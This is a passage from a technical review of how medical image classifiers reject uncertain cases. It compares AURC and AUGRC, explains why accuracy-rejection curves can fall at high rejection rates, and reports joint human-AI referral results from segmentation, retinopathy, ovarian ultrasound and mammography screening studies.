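Ten points give only a rough estimate of the area. Adding the photographs one at a time would give about 3.6% and 2.3%, if the errors are spread evenly within each band. Random rejection would give 10% and 5%. When images have tied scores, *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied images, so file order does not affect the area.

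Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. As the table shows, an error in the most confident band counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage selective risk divides it by only 100 photographs. The clinic's three errors in that band add 0.88 percentage points to the ten-point AURC, while the 58 errors in the two least confident bands add 0.85 points. In AUGRC, the three errors add 0.30 points and the 58 add 0.82.

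*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of each error in AURC. If a share G of all images has a lower confidence score than the error, the error's weight is −ln(1 − G). In AUGRC, its weight is G.

| Share of images with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
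| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

Traub and colleagues found that, on a public test set of everyday pictures, one system was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better, yet had a worse AURC. A few confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this, and they were on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Medical labels can also be doubtful, as the corrected bowel slides showed.

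AUGRC cannot produce that kind of reversal, because it depends only on accuracy and ranking and improves whenever either one does:

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

In this formula, a is accuracy at full coverage and q is the probability that a random wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a random right one. For the clinic, a is 0.9 and q is about 0.80, so AUGRC is 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. Perfect ranking would remove the first term, and only a more accurate classifier could reduce the second. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, including one of tissue slides, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC, so the choice of area can affect which method a paper recommends.

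Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, kept AURC, although three of them also worked on the paper that proposed AUGRC. One reason was that a curve closely related to AUGRC's, which treats every rejected case as if an oracle had corrected it, gives confident errors relatively little weight. This is a fair concern, because a practical threshold will not catch those errors. But AURC's logarithmic weighting of errors is not based on their clinical consequences, and one doubtful label can shift the result in a small test set. AUGRC is the better default for ranking methods, provided that the paper also reports how many errors fall among the most confident tenth of cases.

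Generalised risk is less useful for talking to a patient. At 30% rejection it is 2.6%, but a patient whose photograph the model has accepted faces the selective risk of 3.7%. A clinic also cannot choose a threshold by minimising generalised risk, because this risk reaches zero when the model rejects everything.

### What an area hides from a clinic with one threshold

The area under the curve averages over thresholds that a clinic will never use. Suppose another model also makes 100 errors at full coverage, with 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 25 of them in the ten bands.

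| Rejection rate | Errors left by the clinic's model | Errors left by the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 75 |
| 20% | 42 | 51 |
| 30% | 26 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 70% | 5 | 0 |
| Ten-point AUGRC | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Ten-point AURC | 3.9% | 3.3% |

A clinic whose readers can review only 20% of the photographs should keep its own model, which leaves 42 errors at that rejection rate, compared with 51 for the rival model. The rival has the same AUGRC and a lower AURC, but its advantage is at rejection rates above 20%.

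*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the area under the curve can disagree with the number of missed cases of critical classes at a given coverage. In an experiment with dropout, the method did well at 50–70% coverage and had a good area, but it missed too many of these cases at 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant, similar to the area that stops at 80% rejection. A partial area is still an average, so a paper should also give the errors at the rejection rates a clinic might use, as *ShiftGuard* does.

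The type of error also has no effect on either area. Of the 26 errors left at 30% rejection, 12 are missed disease and 14 are false alarms, but the areas would be the same if 24 were missed disease and 2 were false alarms. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves more generally that any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers gives the same result for two systems whose errors do very different amounts of harm. The system with the lower AURC can even do more harm.

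### Measuring the rejections themselves

Accuracy on the accepted set also ignores how many right answers the clinic throws away. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, start from four counts, which for the clinic at 30% rejection are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 674 | 226 |
| Wrong | 26 | 74 |

They define three measures:

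| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrejected accuracy: how often accepted answers are right | 674 / 700 | 96.3% |
| Classification quality: how often the system accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one | (674 + 74) / 1,000 | 74.8% |
| Rejection quality: the ratio of wrong to right answers among rejected images, divided by the same ratio among all images | (74 / 226) / (100 / 900) | 2.9 |

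Rejection quality above 1 means that the rejected images contain more than their share of errors. It works like the likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test in which the "disease" is a wrong answer. Here the test catches 74% of the wrong answers but also flags 25% of the right ones, which gives a ratio of about 3. Rejection quality is infinite if a system rejects only one image and would have misclassified it, so the measure means little without the rejection rate.

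Classification quality can be calculated from an ordinary accuracy-rejection curve. Let r be the rejection rate and A(r) the accuracy on the accepted set. The share of all images that are accepted and right is A(r)(1 − r). The share that are rejected and wrong is all the errors minus the accepted errors:

(1 − A(0)) − (1 − A(r))(1 − r) = A(r)(1 − r) + r − A(0)

Adding the two shares gives

Q(r) = 2A(r)(1 − r) + r − A(0)

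Now suppose the clinic rejects another group that makes up a share d of all images, and the model is wrong on a fraction p of the group. The accepted right answers, A(r)(1 − r), fall by (1 − p)d, and r rises by d. The change in Q is therefore

−2(1 − p)d + d = (2p − 1)d

Rejecting a group improves classification quality only if p, the model's error rate on that group, is greater than one half.

That condition is hard for a good classifier to meet. Even in its least confident band, the clinic's model is wrong on only 34% of photographs. Q falls from 90% with no rejection to 86.8% at a rejection rate of 10% and 81.6% at 20%, so a clinic that maximised Q would reject nothing. The measure effectively treats a referral as half as bad as an error, and few clinicians would consider a second look at a photograph that bad.

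Condessa and colleagues treat a referral as ρ times as bad as an error and let ρ vary. Rejecting a group is worthwhile when p is greater than ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the clinic should reject the bands with 34 and 24 errors but keep the band with 16, which gives a rejection rate of 20%. If two systems based on the same classifier reject equally many images, the one that leaves fewer errors is better whatever the value of ρ.

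### Curves for segmentation

In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour by labelling each pixel, or each small cube of a three-dimensional scan. An outline is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers measure how well it overlaps an expert's. The usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) / (pixels in the model's outline + pixels in the expert's)

If the model marks 90 pixels, the expert marks 110 and 80 are in both, Dice is 2 × 80 / (90 + 110) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. The curve shows the average Dice score of the retained scans at each rejection rate. For AURC, the risk of a scan is 1 − Dice instead of an error count of 0 or 1. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, calculates AURC from error counts for its classification tasks and from 1 − Dice for its outlines.

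In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023) studied outlines of throat tumours, which doctors need to plan radiotherapy. They plotted the Dice curve for 67 patients, removing the most uncertain cases first and stopping when 10% remained.

This procedure ranks patients against each other, which a clinic can't do when patients arrive one by one. Sahlsten and colleagues therefore also tried thresholds fixed in advance on validation scans. With thresholds based on a validation Dice of 0.85, their two models referred about 22% of patients on average, and Dice improved by 4.7% and 5.0%.

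Like accuracy, average Dice can hide a change in the mix of cases. If a model draws a square tumour 10 pixels wide at the right size but one pixel to the side, Dice is 0.90. For a tumour 40 pixels wide, the same mistake gives 0.975. A rule that rejects scans with low expected Dice will therefore tend to remove small tumours, so the plot should also show how many tumours of each size are retained.

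A system can also reject individual pixels and keep the rest of the outline. The uncertain pixels often lie along the edge of a structure, and rejecting them can raise the score on the rest. But someone planning radiotherapy still has to decide where the edge is. Zenk and colleagues chose to reject whole scans because tasks such as measuring volume or planning treatment usually need a complete outline, though they accept that partial outlines are useful in some applications.

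Rejecting whole scans requires one confidence score per scan. Averaging uncertainty over all pixels is simple but can penalise large structures because they have longer edges. Zenk and colleagues compared this average with several alternatives on five public collections of three-dimensional scans, covering brain tumours, hearts, prostates, lungs with COVID-19 and kidney tumours, plus a simplified two-dimensional brain tumour set. All but the kidney set included test images that differed from the training images, for example by coming from other hospitals or scanners.

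They chose AURC partly because rank correlation, a common alternative, doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. For example, if four scans have risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72 and are correctly ranked from most to least confident, swapping the first two lowers the rank correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two. But the first swap raises AURC by 0.1 and the second by less than 0.002.

The best method overall used five networks trained from different random starts. Each network outlines the structure, and the confidence score is how closely the outlines agree, measured as the average Dice over all ten pairs. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, this method's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with averaged pixel uncertainty. This means the Dice of the retained scans, averaged over all thresholds, was more than 0.1 higher. Part of the gain came from better outlines,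 but the ranking of scans by confidence also improved on every dataset except the kidney scans.

Other methods were less consistent. Two that learned to predict Dice from pixel uncertainty helped on most datasets but did badly on the prostate scans, where they had only 26 training cases. A method that measures how far a scan lies from the training data was the best on most datasets at recognising unfamiliar scans, but it was not the best at finding poor outlines. These tasks differ because a network may outline an organ well on a scan from a new hospital and badly on one from the hospital that supplied its training data.

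Networks can agree on an outline that is wrong. In one kidney scan, they marked masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney. Because they agreed on the wrong region, the confidence score was high, and a threshold would probably have accepted the scan.

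## Why the curve can peak and then fall

The clinic's accuracy-rejection curve rises from 90% with nothing rejected to 98.3% at a rejection rate of 70%, then drops to 97.0% at 90%. The rise is expected, because any useful confidence score makes the model more accurate on the photographs it keeps than on the full set. It is less obvious why the model is less accurate on its most confident 100 photographs than on its most confident 300.

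The size of the rise in accuracy varies widely. *MedJev* (2026), a model that scores candidate answers to questions about medical images, was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test examples and on 92.67% of the 14.4% it was most confident about. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a study of retinal screening, found a much weaker effect. Referring the least confident 10% of cases caught 33 of 229 unsafe decisions, while random referral would have caught about 23. The error rate among the remaining cases fell by only about a twentieth, so that part of the curve is nearly flat.

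### When one more rejection helps

Suppose the accepted set has n images and e errors, and the clinic rejects another m images containing k errors. Accuracy changes by

e/n − (e − k)/(n − m) = m/(n − m) × (k/m − e/n)

The first factor on the right is always positive. Accuracy therefore rises only if k/m, the error rate of the group that leaves, is higher than e/n, the average error rate of the accepted set before it leaves. For four of the clinic's ten bands, this gives:

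| Photographs accepted | Average error rate | Error rate in the next band to go | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 34% | +2.67 |
| 400 | 1.75% | 2% | +0.08 |
| 300 | 1.67% | 1% | −0.33 |
| 200 | 2.0% | 1% | −1.00 |

The first factor also grows as the accepted set shrinks, from 1/9 for the first band to 1 for the last rejection in the table. A small difference in error rates therefore moves the curve much further at high rejection rates.

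If the score ranked images by their true probability of error, the curve would fall only by chance. The next image rejected would always be at least as risky as every image kept, so rejecting it could not raise the expected error rate of the rest. Franc and colleagues proved that this ranking also gives the lowest possible selective risk at any required coverage, even if the classifier is poor. Their result applies to expected loss per image, not to AUC or F1, and does not rule out a dip in a particular test set.

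Uncertainty estimates can be useful even if accuracy does not rise steadily as more inputs are rejected. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) states the usual expectation that accuracy should rise steadily if the estimates are effective, but this is too strict a test of usefulness. The clinic's score is very useful at low rejection rates, even though it ranks a few errors too high.

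### Confident mistakes

At first, a few confident mistakes hardly affect the curve because ordinary errors outnumber them. Once the clinic has rejected 700 photographs, including 95 of the 100 errors, 3 of the 5 errors that remain are in the most confident band.

Some of these may be labeling errors. Suppose specialists re-examine those three photographs and find that the model was right each time. Accuracy at full coverage would rise only from 90.0% to 90.3%, but accuracy on the most confident 100 would rise from 97% to 100%, and the curve would no longer fall.

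Shortcuts are another source of confident mistakes. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied networks that detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, including those not yet diagnosed. As the network rejected more X-rays, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the group with the worst results rose and then fell.

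Jones and colleagues also worked out when accuracy should only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. If confidence is counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, raising the threshold removes the values nearest zero first. When these values form a symmetric bell curve, accuracy rises steadily if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below. For a normal curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 69% with nothing rejected and 82% at a threshold of 1. With a mean of −0.5, it falls from 31% to 18%.

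The chest X-ray group fits neither pattern. Its accuracy started above 50%, but its values had a longer tail on the negative side, where the most confident mistakes lie. Jones and colleagues did not determine which shapes make accuracy rise and then fall. They found that retraining the network to perform well on its worst group made that group's accuracy rise with rejection, but this method requires group labels during training.

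Unfamiliar images can also produce confident mistakes. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, used the term "silent failure" for a wrong answer with a high confidence score. They compared nine scores on four kinds of biomedical image, first on test images like the training data and then under several kinds of dataset shift. The table gives AURC for the simplest score, the largest class probability:

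| Images | No shift | Blur, noise or altered brightness | New site or batch | Unfamiliar form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures. On the unfamiliar skin lesions, the best score reduced AURC only from 49.3% to 45.5%, which is still close to what guessing between benign and malignant would give. These values do not show whether any curve fell, because AURC also increases when the classifier makes more errors at full coverage.

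Individual failures reveal more about the causes. Some malignant lesions from a new clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, so they resembled benign ones. Brightening a photograph could have the same effect by making the skin look smoother. One lesion that the network confidently misclassified lay deep among the benign lesions in its internal representation. Bungert and colleagues could not tell whether this lesion was an under-represented type or had the wrong label.

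Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) reported curves that fall in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks to detect moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, using 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States. They then tested the networks on 42,670 more photographs from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where clinics had used different equipment.

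| Test photographs | Model | Measure | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One network | Accuracy | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| India | One network | Accuracy | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| India | Three networks, averaged | Accuracy | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| United States | One network | AUC | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.949 |
| India | One network | AUC | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
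| India | Three networks, averaged | AUC | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |

As referral rose from 50% to 70%, accuracy fell for six of the twelve methods on the Indian photographs and for none on the American ones. The individual falls in accuracy are not conclusive, since the single network's accuracy dropped by 2.2 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.2 points across training runs. The falls in AUC are far too large for variation between training runs to explain. Without referral, the single network's AUC was higher in India than in the United States, so a clinic that checked only that figure would have had no warning of these falls.

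Not every shift makes the curve peak and fall. Band and colleagues also trained networks without examples of severe retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred, perhaps because severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports another ranking that did not transfer, from a model trained on the same Indian collection. After rejecting 73 of 366 photographs from that collection, the model missed no diseased cases among those it accepted. On a different collection, it accepted about 80% of the photographs and still missed 519 diseased cases among them. The study attributes this to a weak ranking, not just poor calibration. Referral had stopped being useful on the second collection, although the study does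 not show a falling curve.

The most extreme reversal comes from outside imaging. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 had 85.3% accuracy on all questions but only 11.3% accuracy on the 10% it was most confident about.

### Errors that a score does not measure

Some scores miss a whole class of errors by design. For example, a score that measures only disagreement ranks photographs like A in the earlier comparison among the most confident, because all five networks gave A the same probability, 0.6. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 40% of such predictions will be wrong. Twenty such photographs among the most confident 100 would add about eight errors, enough to bend the curve downwards.

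In this case, the problem is visible in a second score, because the errors at the top of the ranking have class probabilities near 0.5. Bungert and colleagues show a similar disagreement on one chest X-ray, where the network's wrong answer had low confidence according to the largest class probability but high confidence according to a score learned during training.

A score based on distance from the training images can miss ambiguous images, because they can look much like the training data. In *ShiftGuard*, the most trusted half of the test images contained 48 errors when ranked by distance and 8 when ranked by entropy. A random half would have contained about 354, so distance was still informative.

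Adding a second score to confidence does not always help decide which predictions to reject. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, studied 811 patients with two ultrasound images each. They averaged the model's two estimates of the probability of cancer and tested whether the difference between the estimates helped to find errors. At about 80% coverage, the model made 43 errors on 651 accepted patients when rejection was based on confidence alone, and 42 when it was also based on the difference. At about 90% coverage, it made 67 errors with either method.

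Arithmetic explains part of this result. If two probabilities average p, they can differ by at most 2p or 2(1 − p), whichever is smaller. For an average of 0.95, the limit is 0.10. Disagreement can therefore vary only slightly among the most confident predictions, which are the ones that make the curve fall.

### When the measure is AUC or F1

AUC can fall even if the model's errors are in the right order. For each diseased image, the model gives some share of the healthy images a lower probability of disease, and AUC is the average of these shares. Rejecting a diseased image therefore raises AUC only if its share is below that average.

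Suppose disease is rare and AUC is 0.90. A diseased photograph given a 0.45 probability of disease may still rank above 97% of the healthy ones. The model classifies it as healthy, so rejecting it removes an error and raises accuracy, but lowers AUC because the photograph was one of the better-ranked diseased ones. This is how the usual confidence rule could raise accuracy and lower AUC in Pugnana and Ruggieri's data on financial distress. F1 can fall for a related reason, as it did for the clinic when the model rejected most of the diseased photographs.

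The class mix can change well before the rejection rate gets high. Nazarov and colleagues set a rejection threshold using separate patients, then applied it to the test patients and rejected 9.4% of them. The model kept 94.1% of the benign cases but only 83.4% of the cancers. Of the 221 cancers it kept, it classified 46 as benign. Patients with cancer made up 32.7% of all test patients and 57.9% of those rejected.

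In Band and colleagues' Indian results, the single network's AUC of 0.554 at 70% referral also suggests an uneven class mix. AUC cannot be lower than sensitivity times specificity, so with equal numbers of diseased and healthy photographs, an accuracy of 85.4% would require an AUC of at least 0.708. One class must therefore have outnumbered the other by roughly two to one or more. The low AUC shows that the network could not separate the classes among the photographs it kept, but it is a poor guide to how many of its answers were right.

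### Chance at the strict end

The clinic's curve falls because the most confident band has 3 errors, while each of the next two has 1. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.6–8.5% with 3 errors in 100 and 0.03–5.4% with 1 in 100, so the intervals overlap heavily. If the five errors among the most confident 300 photographs were scattered at random, three or more would land in the top 100 about 21% of the time, so there are too few data to tell whether the fall is real or due to chance.

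To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 3% and 1%, the clinic would need about 770 photographs in each band. With ten bands, the test set would need nearly 8,000 photographs.

Large test sets can have the same problem in parts of the confidence range that contain few examples. In *MedJev*, accuracy rose with confidence in every populated bin except one, which contained only 5 of the 36,286 examples. Jones and colleagues also warn that their accuracy estimates are noisy at low coverage.

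### What to check when a curve falls

A few checks can separate these causes:

1. Confirm the direction of the score. If someone has sorted an uncertainty score as though it were a confidence score, the curve will usually fall from the start. An AURC above the error rate at full coverage is another warning, because it means that the ranking did worse than random on average.
2. Count the errors behind the fall and calculate an interval. If only a handful are responsible, repeat the analysis on new images before looking for a deeper cause.
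3. Plot the error rate in each confidence band. The accuracy-rejection curve combines all the accepted bands, which makes it hard to see where the errors are.
4. Draw separate curves for each hospital, scanner and fold. A fall that appears only after pooling may come from mixing different confidence scales, a risk with Albzour and Lam's pooled folds.
5. Redraw the curve using accuracy and count the images of each class. If accuracy keeps rising while AUC or F1 falls, the class mix is the likely explanation.
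6. Ask specialists to review the confident errors without seeing the model's answers. They should also review some confident answers that match the labels, which the review of the bowel slides left out.
7. Rank the same images with a second score. If it gives the confident errors low confidence, the first score probably ignores something that matters. If both scores give them high confidence, look for shortcuts, unfamiliar images and wrong labels.

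Even a peak that survives these checks is a poor basis on its own for choosing a rejection rate. Raising the clinic's rejection rate from 50% to 70% improves accuracy by only a third of a percentage point, and readers must examine 200 more photographs to find five errors. The highest measured accuracy is also probably partly due to chance, because choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too high.

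The location of the peak can be just as fragile. Correcting the three doubtful labels would move it from a rejection rate of 70% to 90%, even though the model and its answers would not change. The curve also leaves out the readers' mistakes on the rejected photographs, so the best rejection rate for patients can differ from the rate at the peak.

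## Counting the people who read the rejected images

If every rejected image goes to a human reader, a clinic can count all the errors that reach patients, whoever makes them:

joint error rate = (model errors on accepted images + reader errors on referred images) / (all images)

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, plot the combined error rate of the model and readers against coverage and call this a joint risk-coverage curve. The curve runs from the readers' error rate, when every image is referred, to the model's, when none are. The rate is always calculated over all the images, so a difficult image still counts after the model rejects it.

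Suppose the clinic's readers have diagnosed all 1,000 photographs without seeing the model's answers. They make 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 18 errors in the ten bands, ordered from the model's most confident to its least.

| Referral rate | Model errors on accepted photographs | Reader errors on referred photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 66 | 18 | 84 |
| 20% | 42 | 30 | 72 |
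| 30% | 26 | 38 | 64 |
| 40% | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| 50% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 60% | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| 70% | 5 | 56 | 61 |
| 80% | 4 | 59 | 63 |
| 90% | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| 100% | 0 | 65 | 65 |

The model alone makes 100 errors and the readers alone make 65, but together they make 59 at a referral rate of 50%. If the clinic referred photographs at random, the total would fall in a straight line from 100 to 65 as the referral rate rose, and would be 82.5 at 50%.

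### Where the best point lies

If the model makes k errors on a group of photographs and the readers make h, referring the group changes the total number of errors by h − k. Referral therefore reduces errors only if the readers make fewer than the model. In the last band worth referring, the model makes 6 errors and the readers make 5. In the next band, the model makes 3 and the readers make 4, so referring it adds an error.

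Accuracy on the accepted set rises whenever the model's error rate is higher on the next group rejected than on the images that remain, so it can keep rising long after referrals have stopped helping. Suppose the five model errors in the three most confident bands were spread 1, 2 and 2, starting with the most confident, instead of 3, 1 and 1. Accuracy on the accepted set would then never fall as the rejection rate increased, and would reach 99% at a rejection rate of 90%. The joint system would still do best at a rejection rate of 50%, with 59 errors, compared with 63 at 90%. Konuk and colleagues likewise object to AURC because a curve that ignores the rejected cases can suggest that the model should always abstain.

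The total number of errors also changes very little near its minimum. Between referral rates of 40% and 60%, it changes by only one error, while the readers have 200 more photographs to read. The choice within that range depends mostly on the price of a referral.

A test set of 1,000 photographs is too small to show which rejection rate gives the fewest total errors. Raising the rate from 40% to 50% replaces 6 model errors with 5 reader errors. If those errors fall on different photographs, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 7.5 fewer errors to 5.5 more. The advantage of combining the model with readers over using readers alone, 59 errors against 65, could also be due to chance. The advantage over using the model alone is much too large to be explained that way.

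A model can improve a joint system even if it is less accurate than the readers overall. In the mammography study by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, the combination of software and radiologist outperformed a single radiologist. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared) of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*.

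### Joint curves measured with 66 doctors

To draw a joint curve from real readings, researchers need a human diagnosis for every image, including those the model would have accepted. Konuk and colleagues had these diagnoses for 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours, whose 17,119 ultrasound images came from 20 centres in eight countries. Tissue examination had established each patient's actual diagnosis. About 14 doctors from a pool of 66 assessed each ultrasound examination, and half of the pool had more than five years' experience.

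The researchers trained seven kinds of model on 3,097 of the patients, used 277 for validation and tested on 278. Both the doctors and the models made more errors on cases where the model was less certain. The models made fewer errors than the doctors on the more certain cases, but more on the least certain ones. With a well-chosen threshold, all the joint systems outperformed either doctors or models alone.

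The best threshold varied widely between methods. The joint F1 score peaked at a coverage of 0.6 for Stein variational gradient descent, which trains a varied group of networks together, and at 0.95 for temperature scaling, which rescales the probabilities of an ordinary network. Of 278 patients, the first method would send about 111 to a doctor at its best threshold, and the second about 14.

The seven methods differed much less in performance. Their joint F1 scores, averaged over coverages from 0.5 to 1, all lay between 0.776 and 0.788. The group of networks was the weakest classifier on its own, with an F1 score of 0.741 compared with 0.787 for temperature scaling, which may explain why it needed more help. But with curves this similar in height and so few patients, a handful of cases could also move a peak to a very different coverage.

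Konuk and colleagues repeated the experiment on two hospitals and, separately, on 15 ultrasound devices that they had left out of training. The models alone lost the advantage over doctors that they had on familiar data, and the joint systems needed more referrals to perform well, but they still helped. On images from the unseen devices, the joint systems had an F1 score about 4% higher than that of either doctors or models alone, and they took 75% less of the doctors' time than reading every image would.

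The study also tested another arrangement, in which the model and a less experienced doctor both assess every patient, and an expert decides if the two disagree or the model abstains. Performance then depended less on the kind of model and the threshold, but at least one doctor has to assess every patient.

The peak gains are probably too high. The researchers found the best thresholds on the test patients themselves, and for each model they showed whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint risk. With 278 patients, a single patient changes the error rate by 0.36 percentage points. The doctors' assessments were also retrospective, and nobody read a list containing only the cases a model had rejected.

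### Deferring where the reader is better

An ordinary threshold doesn't account for the reader's accuracy, so it can refer images on which the reader is no better than the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that compares the two. CoDoC learns from the model's disease score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. At each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, using a chosen weight for missed disease against false alarms. It defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician has the advantage.

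Few past cases have nearly the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Otherwise, a difference as small as the clinic's 6 errors against 5 might determine its limits. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, which matters when a hospital uses commercial software it cannot retrain.

In the United Kingdom, two readers normally interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past examinations of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months.

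| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When CoDoC was set to match the cancer detection of double reading, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report a 25% fall in false positives in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a summary of the published version. The specificities in the table imply a fall of about 21%.

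Five commercial systems and three radiologists read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a sputum test for tuberculosis. All five systems did better than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while sending between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to a radiologist. Referral did not improve the two strongest systems.

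Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two systems. They let the rule defer cases in up to ten ranges of scores and fitted those ranges to the test data, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. The results were still very close to those of the model alone. On a joint curve, both systems would do best with almost no referrals. A hospital can run this check on its own past cases before it pays anyone to read the rejected ones.

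Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands let software recall some women for more tests as well as clear healthy ones. Their model gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the examination. Otherwise the software decides alone. The team had 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women and used half to set the thresholds for probability and uncertainty and half to test them.

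The rates in the table come from *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, which published the study. The result for software alone comes from *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*.

| | Examinations read by radiologists | Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
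| Software when certain, double reading otherwise | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Software alone | 0% | 52.8 | Similar to double reading |

HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) gives these rates as percentages, which cannot be right because the whole collection contained 332 cancers found at screening, or 0.8% of examinations.

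The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.96 on the examinations where the software's predictions were certain and 0.87 on the rest. Deciding only the examinations with certain predictions avoided most of the false alarms that the software would have raised if it had decided them all. These decisions would have missed one cancer that screening had found, which one of the two original readers had also missed.

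A simpler strategy, which sent the examinations with the highest cancer scores to radiologists and cleared the rest, needed radiologists to read 91.1% of examinations to maintain performance. The comparison does not isolate the value of the uncertainty measure, because Verboom's software can also recall women whose cancers radiologists would have missed. Software that only clears women can miss cancers that radiologists would have found, but it cannot detect additional ones. Under Verboom's strategy, the software alone would have decided 19% of the recalls, and RSNA reports that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

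### What happened in screening programmes

All these studies combined past decisions that people and software had made separately. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists used the software in daily practice and still read the examinations it tagged as normal. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 women with the software and 38.3 without it, so the higher detection rate did not come from recalling more women.

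The share of recalls that found cancer differed greatly between the two kinds of confident prediction. In the group screened with software, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had the "normal" tag and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. They found 204 cancers in the 541 recalls that followed warnings about suspicious examinations they had first passed over, or one for every 2.7 recalls.

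Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the group without software, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. They report a 56.7% reduction in workload, measured by the number of examinations rather than reading time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with the tag and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, the tagged examinations made up 59.4% of examinations in the group with software but took about 46% of its reading time.

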